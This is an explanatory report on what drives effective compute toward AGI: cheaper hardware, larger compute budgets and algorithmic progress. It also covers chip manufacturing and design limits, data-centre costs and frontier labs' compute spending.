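# Three routes to faster AGI progress: cheaper hardware, more spending on compute, and AI-driven algorithmic research

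## How price, budget and algorithms combine into effective compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Many of the largest AI companies aim to build one within the next decade. Forecasts of when they will succeed, usually called timelines, depend heavily on how much computing power developers will have and how well they will use it. Progress can speed up if computation gets cheaper, developers spend more on it, or researchers find better algorithms, increasingly with AI systems doing part of the research.

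Definitions of AGI differ, so a date predicted under one definition does not apply to another. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower bar, defining AGI as median human ability on most cognitive tasks.

### What developers use compute for

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten, 2026). By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, second *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). "Compute" means the computation available to AI developers, and also the chips that supply it.

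Training compute is used to create a model. Chips process huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to correct errors in its output. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference compute runs the finished model each time it answers a user or carries out a step of an AI agent's work. Experiment compute lets researchers test ideas before they commit to a main training run. They need a lot of it because small tests can be misleading. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. All these uses compete for the same chips, and Bengio and colleagues note that research and development accounts for most of AI companies'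 compute spending.

More training compute has meant stronger models because it allows larger models to be trained on more data. A larger model has more weights in which to store patterns, and a larger dataset gives it more patterns to learn. The compute a run needs grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of data. Researchers who trained series of models of different sizes found that error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. These regularities, called scaling laws, let them predict how a larger model will perform from the results of smaller ones.

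The returns diminish steeply, though. Each further step of improvement takes a multiple of the previous compute, so people in the field count compute in factors of ten. Genewein and colleagues find the scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range but point to cases where the simple versions fail. Improvement also no longer depends only on model size. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, more of it has come from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer before they answer.

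### The identity

Better algorithms change what a given amount of compute is worth. Algorithmic efficiency captures this by asking how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance, compared with an earlier date. If a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train now takes 10²³ and scores the same, efficiency has risen tenfold. The developer can pocket the saving. Or it can spend the full 10²⁴ FLOP anyway and get a model that would have taken 10²⁵ with the old methods. ("Algorithmic" is a slight misnomer, because the measured gains include better training data, which Epoch AI's newsletter suspects of being the larger part.)

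Put together with money and prices, this gives

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying the hardware's price-performance, in FLOP per dollar, by the dollars spent gives physical compute, in FLOP. Multiplying that by algorithmic efficiency, a pure number set to 1 in a chosen baseline year, gives effective compute. Effective compute is therefore the compute a developer would have needed in the baseline year to get the same result.

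Take some invented round numbers. A developer spends $100 million on a training run at 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which buys 10²⁶ FLOP. Four years later it spends $1.6 billion, a dollar buys twice as much, and algorithms are eight times as efficient. Physical compute has grown 16 × 2 = 32 times. Effective compute has grown 16 × 2 × 8 = 256 times, to about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in terms of the first year's algorithms. Now count in doublings: four from the budget, one from hardware and three from algorithms make eight. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

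log(effective compute) = log(dollars) + log(FLOP per dollar) + log(efficiency)

On that scale it makes sense to say that the budget supplied half of the growth, algorithms three eighths and cheaper hardware one eighth.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year price-performance improves by a factor of about 1.5, investment in compute grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together, these rates increase effective compute by a factor of 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. On a logarithmic scale, hardware contributes about 17% of the growth, spending 38% and algorithms 45%. Hardware and spending together imply that physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year, which roughly matches the growth in the largest training runs, about fourfold a year by their figures or fivefold by those of Bengio and colleagues. The algorithmic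 estimate is much less certain. Genewein and colleagues also cite an estimate of sixfold a year, which would double the total.

### Where the three-way split comes from

Ajeya Cotra popularized the split into price, budget and algorithms in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report she wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and shared as a working draft. She asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

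She put most of her effort into estimating how much compute such a model would take with the algorithms of 2020. She used six hypotheses based on biology. Some start from the computation a human brain performs each second, one from the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, and another from the computation all animal brains performed over the course of evolution. The resulting estimates vary widely, and the medians of the brain-based ones alone ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP, depending on how long a stretch of behaviour the model must complete before it gets useful feedback. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, points out that it is an assumption that brain-sized compute would yield AGI at all.

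The supply side was quicker work. Cotra had the price of compute halving every 2.5 years. She had spending on the largest run reaching $1 billion in 2025 and then doubling every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. Algorithmic progress halved the requirement every two to three years. All the trends eventually levelled off. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year in which

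dollars × FLOP per dollar ≥ (compute required with 2020 algorithms) ÷ algorithmic efficiency

Multiplying both sides by algorithmic efficiency turns the left side into effective compute. The answer is the same whether we treat better algorithms as reducing the compute required or as increasing the compute available.

Her central date came out around 2050, and the reason it now looks late says something about the arithmetic. By her own account, algorithmic progress was the component she had spent the least time on. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her figure of roughly 1.3 times a year with a later estimate of 3 times. She was close on spending and on price, and left out the lengthening of training runs. The net result was expected growth of 3.6 times a year in effective compute, against an actual 10.7. Over five years a gap of that size compounds to a factor of more than 200. (Training-run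 length appears as a separate factor in that comparison because "spending" there means money for chips and data centres. Where "dollars" means the cost of the run itself, a longer run simply costs more.)

*The Colliding Exponentials of AI* also multiplied these trends at about the same time. It projected gains from 2020 to 2030 of 100 to 1,000 times from algorithms, 1,000 to 10,000 times from budgets and 8 to 13 times from hardware. The combined gain is 800,000 to 130 million times, a wide range because the uncertainties multiply too. The budget range looks high even by the essay's own figures, which put GPT-3's training cost at $4.6 million and the largest runs of 2030 at $1–10 billion, an increase of roughly 200 to 2,000 times. The author later added a note expressing less confidence about algorithms.

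A later series, *Transformative AI and Compute*, explicitly describes Cotra's supply side as a product of compute cost, spending and algorithmic progress. It credits a 2018 analysis by Carey with dividing the growth of training compute into price and spending. When the series appeared, it was still unclear how much of the past growth came from each.

### Continuing trends and accelerating ones

A route accelerates progress only when its factor starts to grow faster than before, so that its trend bends upward on a logarithmic scale. If price-performance keeps improving by a factor of 1.5 every year, a dollar buys more each year and the total gain becomes enormous, but the trend stays a straight line, which any sensible forecast already includes.

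Suppose AGI needed a thousand times today's effective compute (nobody knows the true figure). At the rates given by Genewein and colleagues, effective compute grows 11.25 times a year, so this would take about 34 months. If hardware improved 2 times a year instead of 1.5, it would take about 31 months. If budgets stopped growing while hardware and algorithms stayed on trend, it would take about 55. In this example, continued budget growth matters far more than faster hardware progress, but only the faster hardware progress would count as a speed-up relative to the forecast.

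Growth is exponential when its rate is constant and hyperbolic when its rate rises with the quantity that is growing. AI progress might become hyperbolic if better systems did better AI research, which produced still better systems. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in finite time, but real processes run into limits well before that. Genewein and colleagues expect an S-shaped curve eventually, though they add that nobody knows where the curve will start to flatten.

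### The date of AGI and the path to it

When AGI arrives is one question. What the years before it look like is another, and the same date is compatible with very different paths. Imagine three worlds in which effective compute grows a millionfold in six years:

| Path | Growth in year 1 | Total growth after 3 years | Growth in year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10× | 1,000× | 10× |
| Front-loaded | 100× | about 32,000× | 1.8× |
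| Self-accelerating | 1.8× | about 32× | 100× |

Halfway through, the front-loaded world has a thousand times the effective compute of the self-accelerating one. A burst of spending that then hits a ceiling would produce something like the middle row. People in the self-accelerating world would see little unusual for years, then have very little time to react.

AI ability need not follow the same curve as effective compute. Genewein and colleagues think steady exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in the best systems' abilities. Bengio and colleagues present OECD scenarios for AI ability that range from a stall by 2030, like that of passenger aircraft speeds after 1960, to an acceleration like that of DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020. The OECD's analysts consider the whole range plausible.

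### What the identity simplifies

The identity always holds as arithmetic, but a forecast that extrapolates each factor separately and multiplies the results can go wrong because it treats the factors as independent. For example, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as dependent on experiment compute, so a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress.

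The identity also makes all mixes of the factors with the same product equivalent. Ten times the money with old algorithms counts the same as the old budget with algorithms ten times as efficient. This holds only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and some do not. Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments that compared the transformer, the network design behind most current models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. No single number in the formula can represent this kind of improvement, because its value rises with the size of the run. These runs were very small, so the advantage at today's scale has to be extrapolated.

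Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, breaks the equivalence differently. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the training compute, but this apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency depends on the teacher already existing. A developer whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train cannot use distillation to get a better model with another 10²⁵ FLOP.

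A similar problem arises when the compute is used to run AI systems as researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to models that treat research labour as one quantity, in which enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. Such a model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and finds it equally implausible that enough copies of a weak AI would match a strong researcher. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks an AI can perform, from efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute yields on those tasks. Running more copies of an AI does not help with tasks it cannot perform. The paper uses "effective compute" to mean inference compute counted in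 equivalent human researchers, so its figures are not comparable with those for training.

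## How materials, manufacturing and chip design make computation cheaper

An AI chip is a piece of silicon with billions of transistors, microscopic switches that turn a current on and off. How much computation a dollar buys depends on how these chips are made, designed and run. Materials and lithography, the printing of circuits with light, determine how small a transistor can be and how much power it uses. A transistor's size affects how many fit on a chip and what each one costs. Designers arrange the transistors into circuits that multiply and add, and memory and packaging determine how fast data reach those circuits. A data centre has to supply power, cooling and networking, and its operators have to keep the chips busy.

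Few companies work at the leading edge of chip design or manufacturing. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and three firms make most of the memory those chips use. Nvidia designed the chips that supply about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Its main AI chips so far are the P100 (2016), V100 (2017), A100 (2020), H100 (2022), B200 (2024) and Rubin (2026).

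### Moore's law and the end of Dennard scaling

For decades, computing got cheaper mostly because transistors shrank. Moore's law, named after the Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a trend that no physical principle guarantees.

Dennard scaling explains why smaller transistors were also faster without overheating. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM set it out in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

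power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

If every dimension of a transistor and its voltage shrink by a factor of k, its capacitance falls by a factor of k, its voltage squared falls by a factor of k², and it can switch k times as fast. At that speed, it therefore uses 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays constant. With k = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and uses the same power.

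In the mid-2000s this stopped working because the voltage could not be lowered any further. A transistor that is "off" still leaks a little current. At room temperature it takes at least 60 millivolts on the transistor's gate to cut that current tenfold, so a switch that must cut it by a factor of 100,000 needs at least 0.3 volts for this alone. The limit comes from the thermal energy of the electrons, so changing an ordinary transistor's material or shape cannot remove it. If voltage and frequency stay fixed, shrinking transistors by a factor of k cuts the power of each only k-fold but fits k² as many in the same area, so the heat per area rises. Clock speeds have topped out at 1 to 5 gigahertz since then, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023).

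Transistor density kept rising for longer, but its growth has slowed too. According to TSMC figures collected by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, theoretical density rose by 74% to 88% per generation down to the 5-nanometre process, then by 30% for the next, and TSMC forecast little more than 10% for the one due in 2025. (Names like "5-nanometre" are marketing labels and no longer measure any part of the transistor.) The cost per transistor has also stopped falling reliably. At the prices of complete Nvidia servers, a dollar bought 0.9 million transistors with the V100, 1.9 million with the A100 and 1.8 million with the H100.

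### What designers do with the transistors

Dally (2024), *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, a slide deck that Nvidia's chief scientist prepared for a US National Academies workshop, says that single chips became 5,000 times faster at running AI models over 12 years. He credited 32× to simpler number formats, 12.5× to more complex instructions, 3× to better manufacturing processes, 2× to larger chips and 2× to sparsity, a way to skip multiplications by zero.

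Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic per instruction. Before a chip can multiply anything, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and collect the numbers, which uses about 30 picojoules in Dally's example. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the energy of the arithmetic. AI mostly consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, so in 2017 Nvidia added circuits called tensor cores, which multiply small grids with a single instruction. Each of these instructions does 110 picojoules' worth of arithmetic, which reduces the overhead to about a quarter of the arithmetic energy. This was a large gain, but designers can't repeat it because most of the overhead is now gone.

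Chips can also run neural networks faster by using shorter numbers. Scientific computing often needs 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits, but neural networks work with much less precise ones because small rounding errors tend to average out over many additions. Multiplier circuits grow roughly with the square of the number of digits, as the work does in long multiplication by hand, and shorter numbers also take less memory and less time to move. As a rule of thumb, halving the number of bits doubles the speed.

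AI developers have gone from using 32 bits for each number to 16, then 8, and now sometimes 4. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the chip applies a shared scaling factor to each small block of numbers to extend their range. Two more halvings would reach a single bit, and accuracy suffers well before that. Epoch AI judges that developers had captured most of the easy gains from reducing precision by 2025.

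This matters for forecasts because the best-known trend for AI chips includes gains from the format changes. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that AI chips improve far faster than Moore's law, with the 2024 version putting the increase in speed at a thousandfold in eight years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that this figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 with 4-bit arithmetic on the B200, and also counts sparsity. They consider it implausible that the number of bits can keep falling.

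### How much came from manufacturing

On a logarithmic scale, number formats account for 41% of the gain Dally reports, complex instructions for 30%, manufacturing processes for 13%, and chip size and sparsity for 8% each. Nvidia's *Heeding Huang's Law* attributes a factor of 2.5 in a thousandfold gain over a decade to smaller transistors, which is also 13% on a logarithmic scale.

This accounting probably understates manufacturing's contribution. Transistor density rose about sixfold between TSMC's N12 and N5 processes alone, and tensor cores use many of the added transistors. Without those transistors, designers would have had less room for the circuits that Dally counts as design. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divide the roughly 3.2× speedup from the A100 to the H100 differently, into 1.5× from density, 1.4× from a faster clock and 1.5× from more operations per transistor in each clock cycle.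 By their breakdown, density accounts for about a third of the gain.

Transistors per dollar did not improve between those two chips, so the whole gain in FLOP per dollar, about 2.1 times, came from more FLOP per transistor. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) treats efficiency as a product of four factors (silicon, number formats, architecture and systems) and similarly argues that transistor improvements no longer account for all of the gains in the wider trend. The factors depend on each other, so their contributions can't be separated exactly, but design has clearly contributed more than manufacturing since about 2012.

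### Memory, packaging and the gap between peak and useful FLOP

Chips sit idle when data arrive too slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips grew by 62% a year from 2007 to 2025, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read their main memory, grew by 23%. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only about 8% a year.

The P100 could do about 26 operations in the time it took to read one byte from memory. By Nvidia's specifications, Rubin can do about 210 at 16 bits and 910 at 8 bits. Running a chatbot for a single user takes only two operations per byte at 8 bits per weight. To produce each new token, a word or part of a word, the chip reads essentially every weight the model uses and does one multiplication and one addition with it. Operators therefore serve hundreds of requests together, so that the chip does more operations with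 each weight it reads.

Advanced packaging helps by putting more silicon and memory close together. High-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia has used since 2016, is made of memory chips stacked on top of each other next to the processor. Packaging can also join separate pieces of silicon, called dies, whose size is limited by the area a lithography machine can expose at once. Nvidia's B200 joins two dies of the maximum size so that they work as one chip. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) predicts that packaging will play a central part in further growth, since smaller transistors alone cannot meet demand.

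Peak speed can therefore be a poor guide to useful work. The research firm SemiAnalysis raised a B300 chip's output on DeepSeek R1, a large open model, from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens per second with software changes alone. In its tests of the same model, the best configuration of the newer GB300 system was 17 times as fast as the best H100 configuration at 8 bits, far more than the difference in peak speed. The gains are likely smaller in training, which reuses each weight across many examples and so depends less on memory.

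### What a FLOP costs

All of this comes together in one formula:

cost per useful FLOP = lifetime cost of equipment, power and operation ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × lifetime in seconds)

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve on average, including the time they stand idle.

Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives cost estimates from Foxconn, which builds the Rubin servers. A one-gigawatt site costs up to $47 billion and holds 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. Electricity costs $1.3 billion a year and depreciation $7.8 billion, which implies that the site is written off over about six years. If we assume another $0.9 billion a year for staff, repairs and insurance, the total is $10 billion a year.

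Each rack has 72 Rubin chips with a combined peak of 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at 8 bits, so the site's peak is about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. If it averages 30% of that, it delivers about 4.2 × 10²⁸ useful FLOP in a year. Dividing that by $10 billion gives about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then cost roughly $24 million, or about $100 million with 16-bit arithmetic, at which Rubin is 4.4 times slower.

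These costs are for an owner who pays no interest. Borrowing at 8% would add about $1.9 billion a year on the average balance, and a company that rents chips also pays the owner's profit. When chips are scarce, rents can rise even as hardware costs trend down, as happened in 2026.

In this example, free electricity would cut the cost by 13%, halving the price of the racks would cut it by 27%, and raising average utilisation from 30% to 45% would cut it by a third. If the equipment became obsolete after four years instead of six, the cost would rise by 40%. This is a real possibility for frontier training, since Epoch AI finds a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it.

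Cheaper chip fabrication would do little on its own to lower the cost of computation. A Bernstein estimate in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* puts the chip foundry's share at only 2.5% to 3% of the capital cost of a data centre built with Nvidia's previous generation. Halving the foundry's charges would lower the total by less than 2%. Better manufacturing matters mainly because it lets each chip do more computation, which spreads the data centre's other costs over more FLOP.

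Electricity is a small part of the cost of computation, but data centers need a lot of it. Epoch AI estimates that a site needs about 2.4 times the power its AI chips draw, once the rest of the server, other computing equipment, cooling and losses are included. The B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of four years earlier, an improvement of about 32% a year. Energy efficiency has improved about as fast as price-performance, so electricity has not come to dominate the cost.

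### How fast price-performance has improved

Estimates for AI chips range from about 1.3 to 1.5 times a year. They cover different chips and count different kinds of arithmetic:

| Estimate | Chips and period | Arithmetic counted | Yearly gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, older study | Top GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 26% |
| Epoch AI, hardware database | Leading AI chips, to 2024 | 16-bit and 32-bit | 30% |
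| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% |
| Epoch AI, sales-weighted | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | Adjusted for number of bits | 49% |

Growth in performance per dollar for whole AI supercomputers fits the lower figures. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports Epoch AI's finding that their performance grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so performance per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year.

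Del Sozzo and colleagues get a higher 16-bit figure partly because they treat tensor cores and older circuits as one series, so their trend includes the 2017 jump. They also use 32-bit speeds for chips from before 2016, which had no 16-bit hardware, so their 41% includes a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit. Nvidia publishes no official prices for most of these chips, and the researchers had to leave about a third of their 102 chips out of the per-dollar analysis.

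The 49% figure is the newest, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still listed it in November 2026. Its 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all chips sold by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. It measures performance as operations per second multiplied by bits of precision, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision scores no higher.

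Three years is a short period, though, and progress was very uneven. Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to the B200 generation. The adjustment for bits is also imperfect. The GB300 scores about a third higher per dollar than the GB200 because it has circuits that are unusually fast at 4 bits. Its chips are no faster at 8 bits, so the gain only helps developers who can use the 4-bit format.

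In the longer comparison, Epoch AI finds the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch nine years earlier, which also works out to a gain of 49% a year. It seems reasonable to assume that the cost-effectiveness of AI chips has recently grown about 1.5 times a year, with 1.3 as a cautious long-run rate. The choice of rate affects other estimates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's older trend of about 1.3 to remove hardware gains from the falling price of AI services, and attributes the remaining threefold yearly fall to algorithms. With a hardware rate of 1.5, the remaining fall would be about 2.6-fold.

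### Advances still to come

Engineers are working on several ways to continue the trend:

| Advance | What it would change | Stage in 2026 | From demonstration to mass production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-all-around transistors | Less leakage and modestly higher density | Mass production, though Rubin still uses an older design | About 5 years (2017–2022) for the stacked-sheet version |
| High-NA EUV lithography | Finer features in a single exposure | Chipmakers have machines and are preparing to use them | About 13 years for the original EUV (2006–2019) |
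| Two-dimensional semiconductors | Channels a few atoms thick, so shorter transistors that still switch off | Laboratory | Unknown; first single-layer transistor in 2011 |
| Stacked chips | Shorter distances between logic and memory | Memory stacks are standard; stacked logic is spreading | About 2 years for memory stacks (2013–2015) |
| Optical links | Less energy and delay in moving data between chips | In network switches; direct links to processors in development | Optical switches arrived about a year after Nvidia announced them |

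In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate that controls the current surrounds the channel on every side, which reduces leakage. TSMC forecast a density gain of little more than 10% for its gate-all-around process, so on its own this change provides a much smaller gain than older process generations did.

High-NA machines use larger optics to focus the light more sharply. ASML's technical chief said in 2022 that he expected this to be the last such step in optics. The machines also expose only half as much area at once as earlier machines. Designers of AI chips that already fill the whole field would have to join more, smaller dies and depend even more on packaging.

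Two-dimensional semiconductors are much further from mass production. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University built a working processor from molybdenum disulfide with 5,900 transistors, while a Rubin chip has 336 billion, according to the trade publication Hashrate Index. If such a material were ready for engineering today and then took as long as EUV did, it would reach mass production around 2039. AI systems that help discover materials and design chips might shorten this, but companies would still have to build and equip factories.

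Chip stacking and optical links look more important for the next five years. They keep the arithmetic circuits supplied with data more of the time, though they do little to reduce the cost of a transistor or raise peak speed. The gap between peak and useful FLOP leaves a lot to gain. Nvidia's current Spectrum-6 switch already has optical components inside its package. One drawback of stacking is that chips in the middle of a stack are hard to cool.

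### Physical and economic limits

Today's chips are far from the most fundamental physical limit on energy efficiency. Erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 drawing 700 watts uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each 16-bit operation, over a hundred million times as much. Even if each operation erases thousands of bits, the chip still uses well above the minimum energy.

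Ordinary transistors can't get close to that limit because of the 60-millivolt rule. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that laboratories researching replacements are aiming for improvements of about twofold, not thousands of times. Sanders wrote his doctorate on such alternatives, so this is an informed judgement.

The remaining gains from chip design are harder to estimate. The H100 uses about 80,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, which suggests waste. But Google designed its TPU v4 specifically for AI and achieved almost the same efficiency as Nvidia's A100, which suggests that both were near the best that designers could then do. Dally expects another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement. He works for Nvidia, which sells the chips, but he has also overseen much of the progress so far.

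Economic limits may take effect earlier. Each new process needs more expensive factories and machines, and only a few buyers can afford the first chips they produce. Memory has become a bottleneck, and by late 2025 it was the most expensive component of an AI chip. Prices could still fall somewhat without any technical progress, because profit margins are high. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Much of that gap exists because Google pays roughly what its chips cost to make, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit.

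### Testing a forecast from 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that FLOP per dollar would increase 10- to 100-fold over about 15 years. Extrapolating the past trend of 27% a year gave them a 38-fold increase, while a 100-fold increase would require 36% a year. They expected improvements in density and clock speed to slow, and thought chip design was the most promising source of further gains.

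So far, progress has been at or above the top of the range. In Epoch AI's sales data, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, compared with the 2.3-fold rise expected on a path to a 100-fold gain in 15 years. If growth of 49% a year lasted for 15 years, the gain would be about 400-fold. At 36%, the low end of the confidence interval, it would be 100-fold. The rates from Del Sozzo and colleagues would give a 60-fold gain for 32-bit arithmetic and a 170-fold gain for 16-bit.

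A comparison of complete systems, the basis the two forecasters used, is less flattering to the hardware. They put an eight-chip H100 server at $349,000. Set against a Rubin rack at Foxconn's price of $9.1 million, the gains over about three years are:

| Arithmetic | Gain in peak FLOP per dollar | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 1.4× | 11% |
| 8-bit on both | 3.0× | 44% |
| 4-bit on Rubin, 8-bit on the H100 | 6.0× | 82% |

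At 16 bits, progress has been slower than the bottom of the forecast range. The H100 has also become cheaper. SemiAnalysis later priced an H100 server at $250,000 including networking and storage, which gives it as many 16-bit FLOP per dollar as the Rubin rack. Nvidia has used the space on its newest chips for low-precision arithmetic, and developers who can't use low precision have gained little.

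The 8-bit comparison is the fairest single test, because both chips support the format and developers now commonly use it. By that measure, the forecast was too pessimistic for its first three years, but it is much less clear whether it will be wrong over fifteen. Nvidia can move chip area from 16-bit to 8-bit circuits only once, and few similar steps remain after the move to 4 bits. A hundredfold gain by the late 2030s now looks more like a central estimate than a ceiling, but a 400-fold gain would require new sources of improvement as large as tensor cores and low precision.

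## How larger compute budgets speed progress, and what limits them

If chips give 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, a developer with a fixed budget would wait almost six years for ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so OpenAI reached a tenfold increase in less than two years. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for little more than a quarter of the 17-fold growth, and most of the rest came from spending more.

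### What the money buys

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed. OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. With one million, a developer could carry out dozens of training runs at once, each as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

The final training run of a new model uses a minority of a developer's compute. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, projected a somewhat larger share for research in 2025. Epoch AI's breakdown of those projections shows $4.1 billion for training and research compute and $2.7 billion for inference, out of total costs of $9.7 billion.

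A bigger compute budget lets a developer train a larger next model, test more ideas at sizes closer to the main training run, and serve the finished model to more customers, whose payments fund the training and experiments.

How a developer divides its compute budget matters almost as much as how large the budget is. If total compute triples while the research share falls from 60% to 50%, research compute grows only 2.5-fold. A company that cannot meet customer demand might expand its compute very quickly and still have little extra for its next model.

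### Why budgets can move faster than chips

A new generation of chips takes years to design and manufacture, but a company with a larger budget can rent chips that are already running and start using them within weeks. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis belonging to its competitor xAI, along with part of a second site. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and the price of the whole deal at up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic had roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 alone added about a quarter to that total.

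Anthropic's compute bill rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third, more than tripling in six months. On its recent trend, hardware price-performance improves by about 22% over the same length of time.

Getting compute quickly costs more, though. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion of its third-quarter compute bill on short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones, according to its amended share prospectus of November 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). So although the bill tripled, Anthropic probably got well under three times the compute. Renting a competitor's data centre also adds no chips to the world's total.

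Longer contracts are cheaper but bind a company for years. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Data centres are usually measured by the power they draw, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

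Anthropic's prospectus, first published in October, discloses large commitments to buy compute. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts them at $441 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) counts at least $269 billion owed to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) puts the total at about $800 billion. The totals depend on what they include. Parekh's earlier count of $750 billion, from a draft of the filing, included up to $150 billion still under negotiation. In September, Parekh put OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion.

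Anthropic's $441 billion in commitments would cover eleven years of spending at its current rate, but only about two if its spending keeps quadrupling. The commitments look reckless if one expects spending to stay flat, and ordinary if one expects it to keep quadrupling.

### Current growth rates

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Josh You compares this fourfold annual growth with about threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI started from a larger base and planned to spend roughly $50 billion in 2026, triple its 2025 total.

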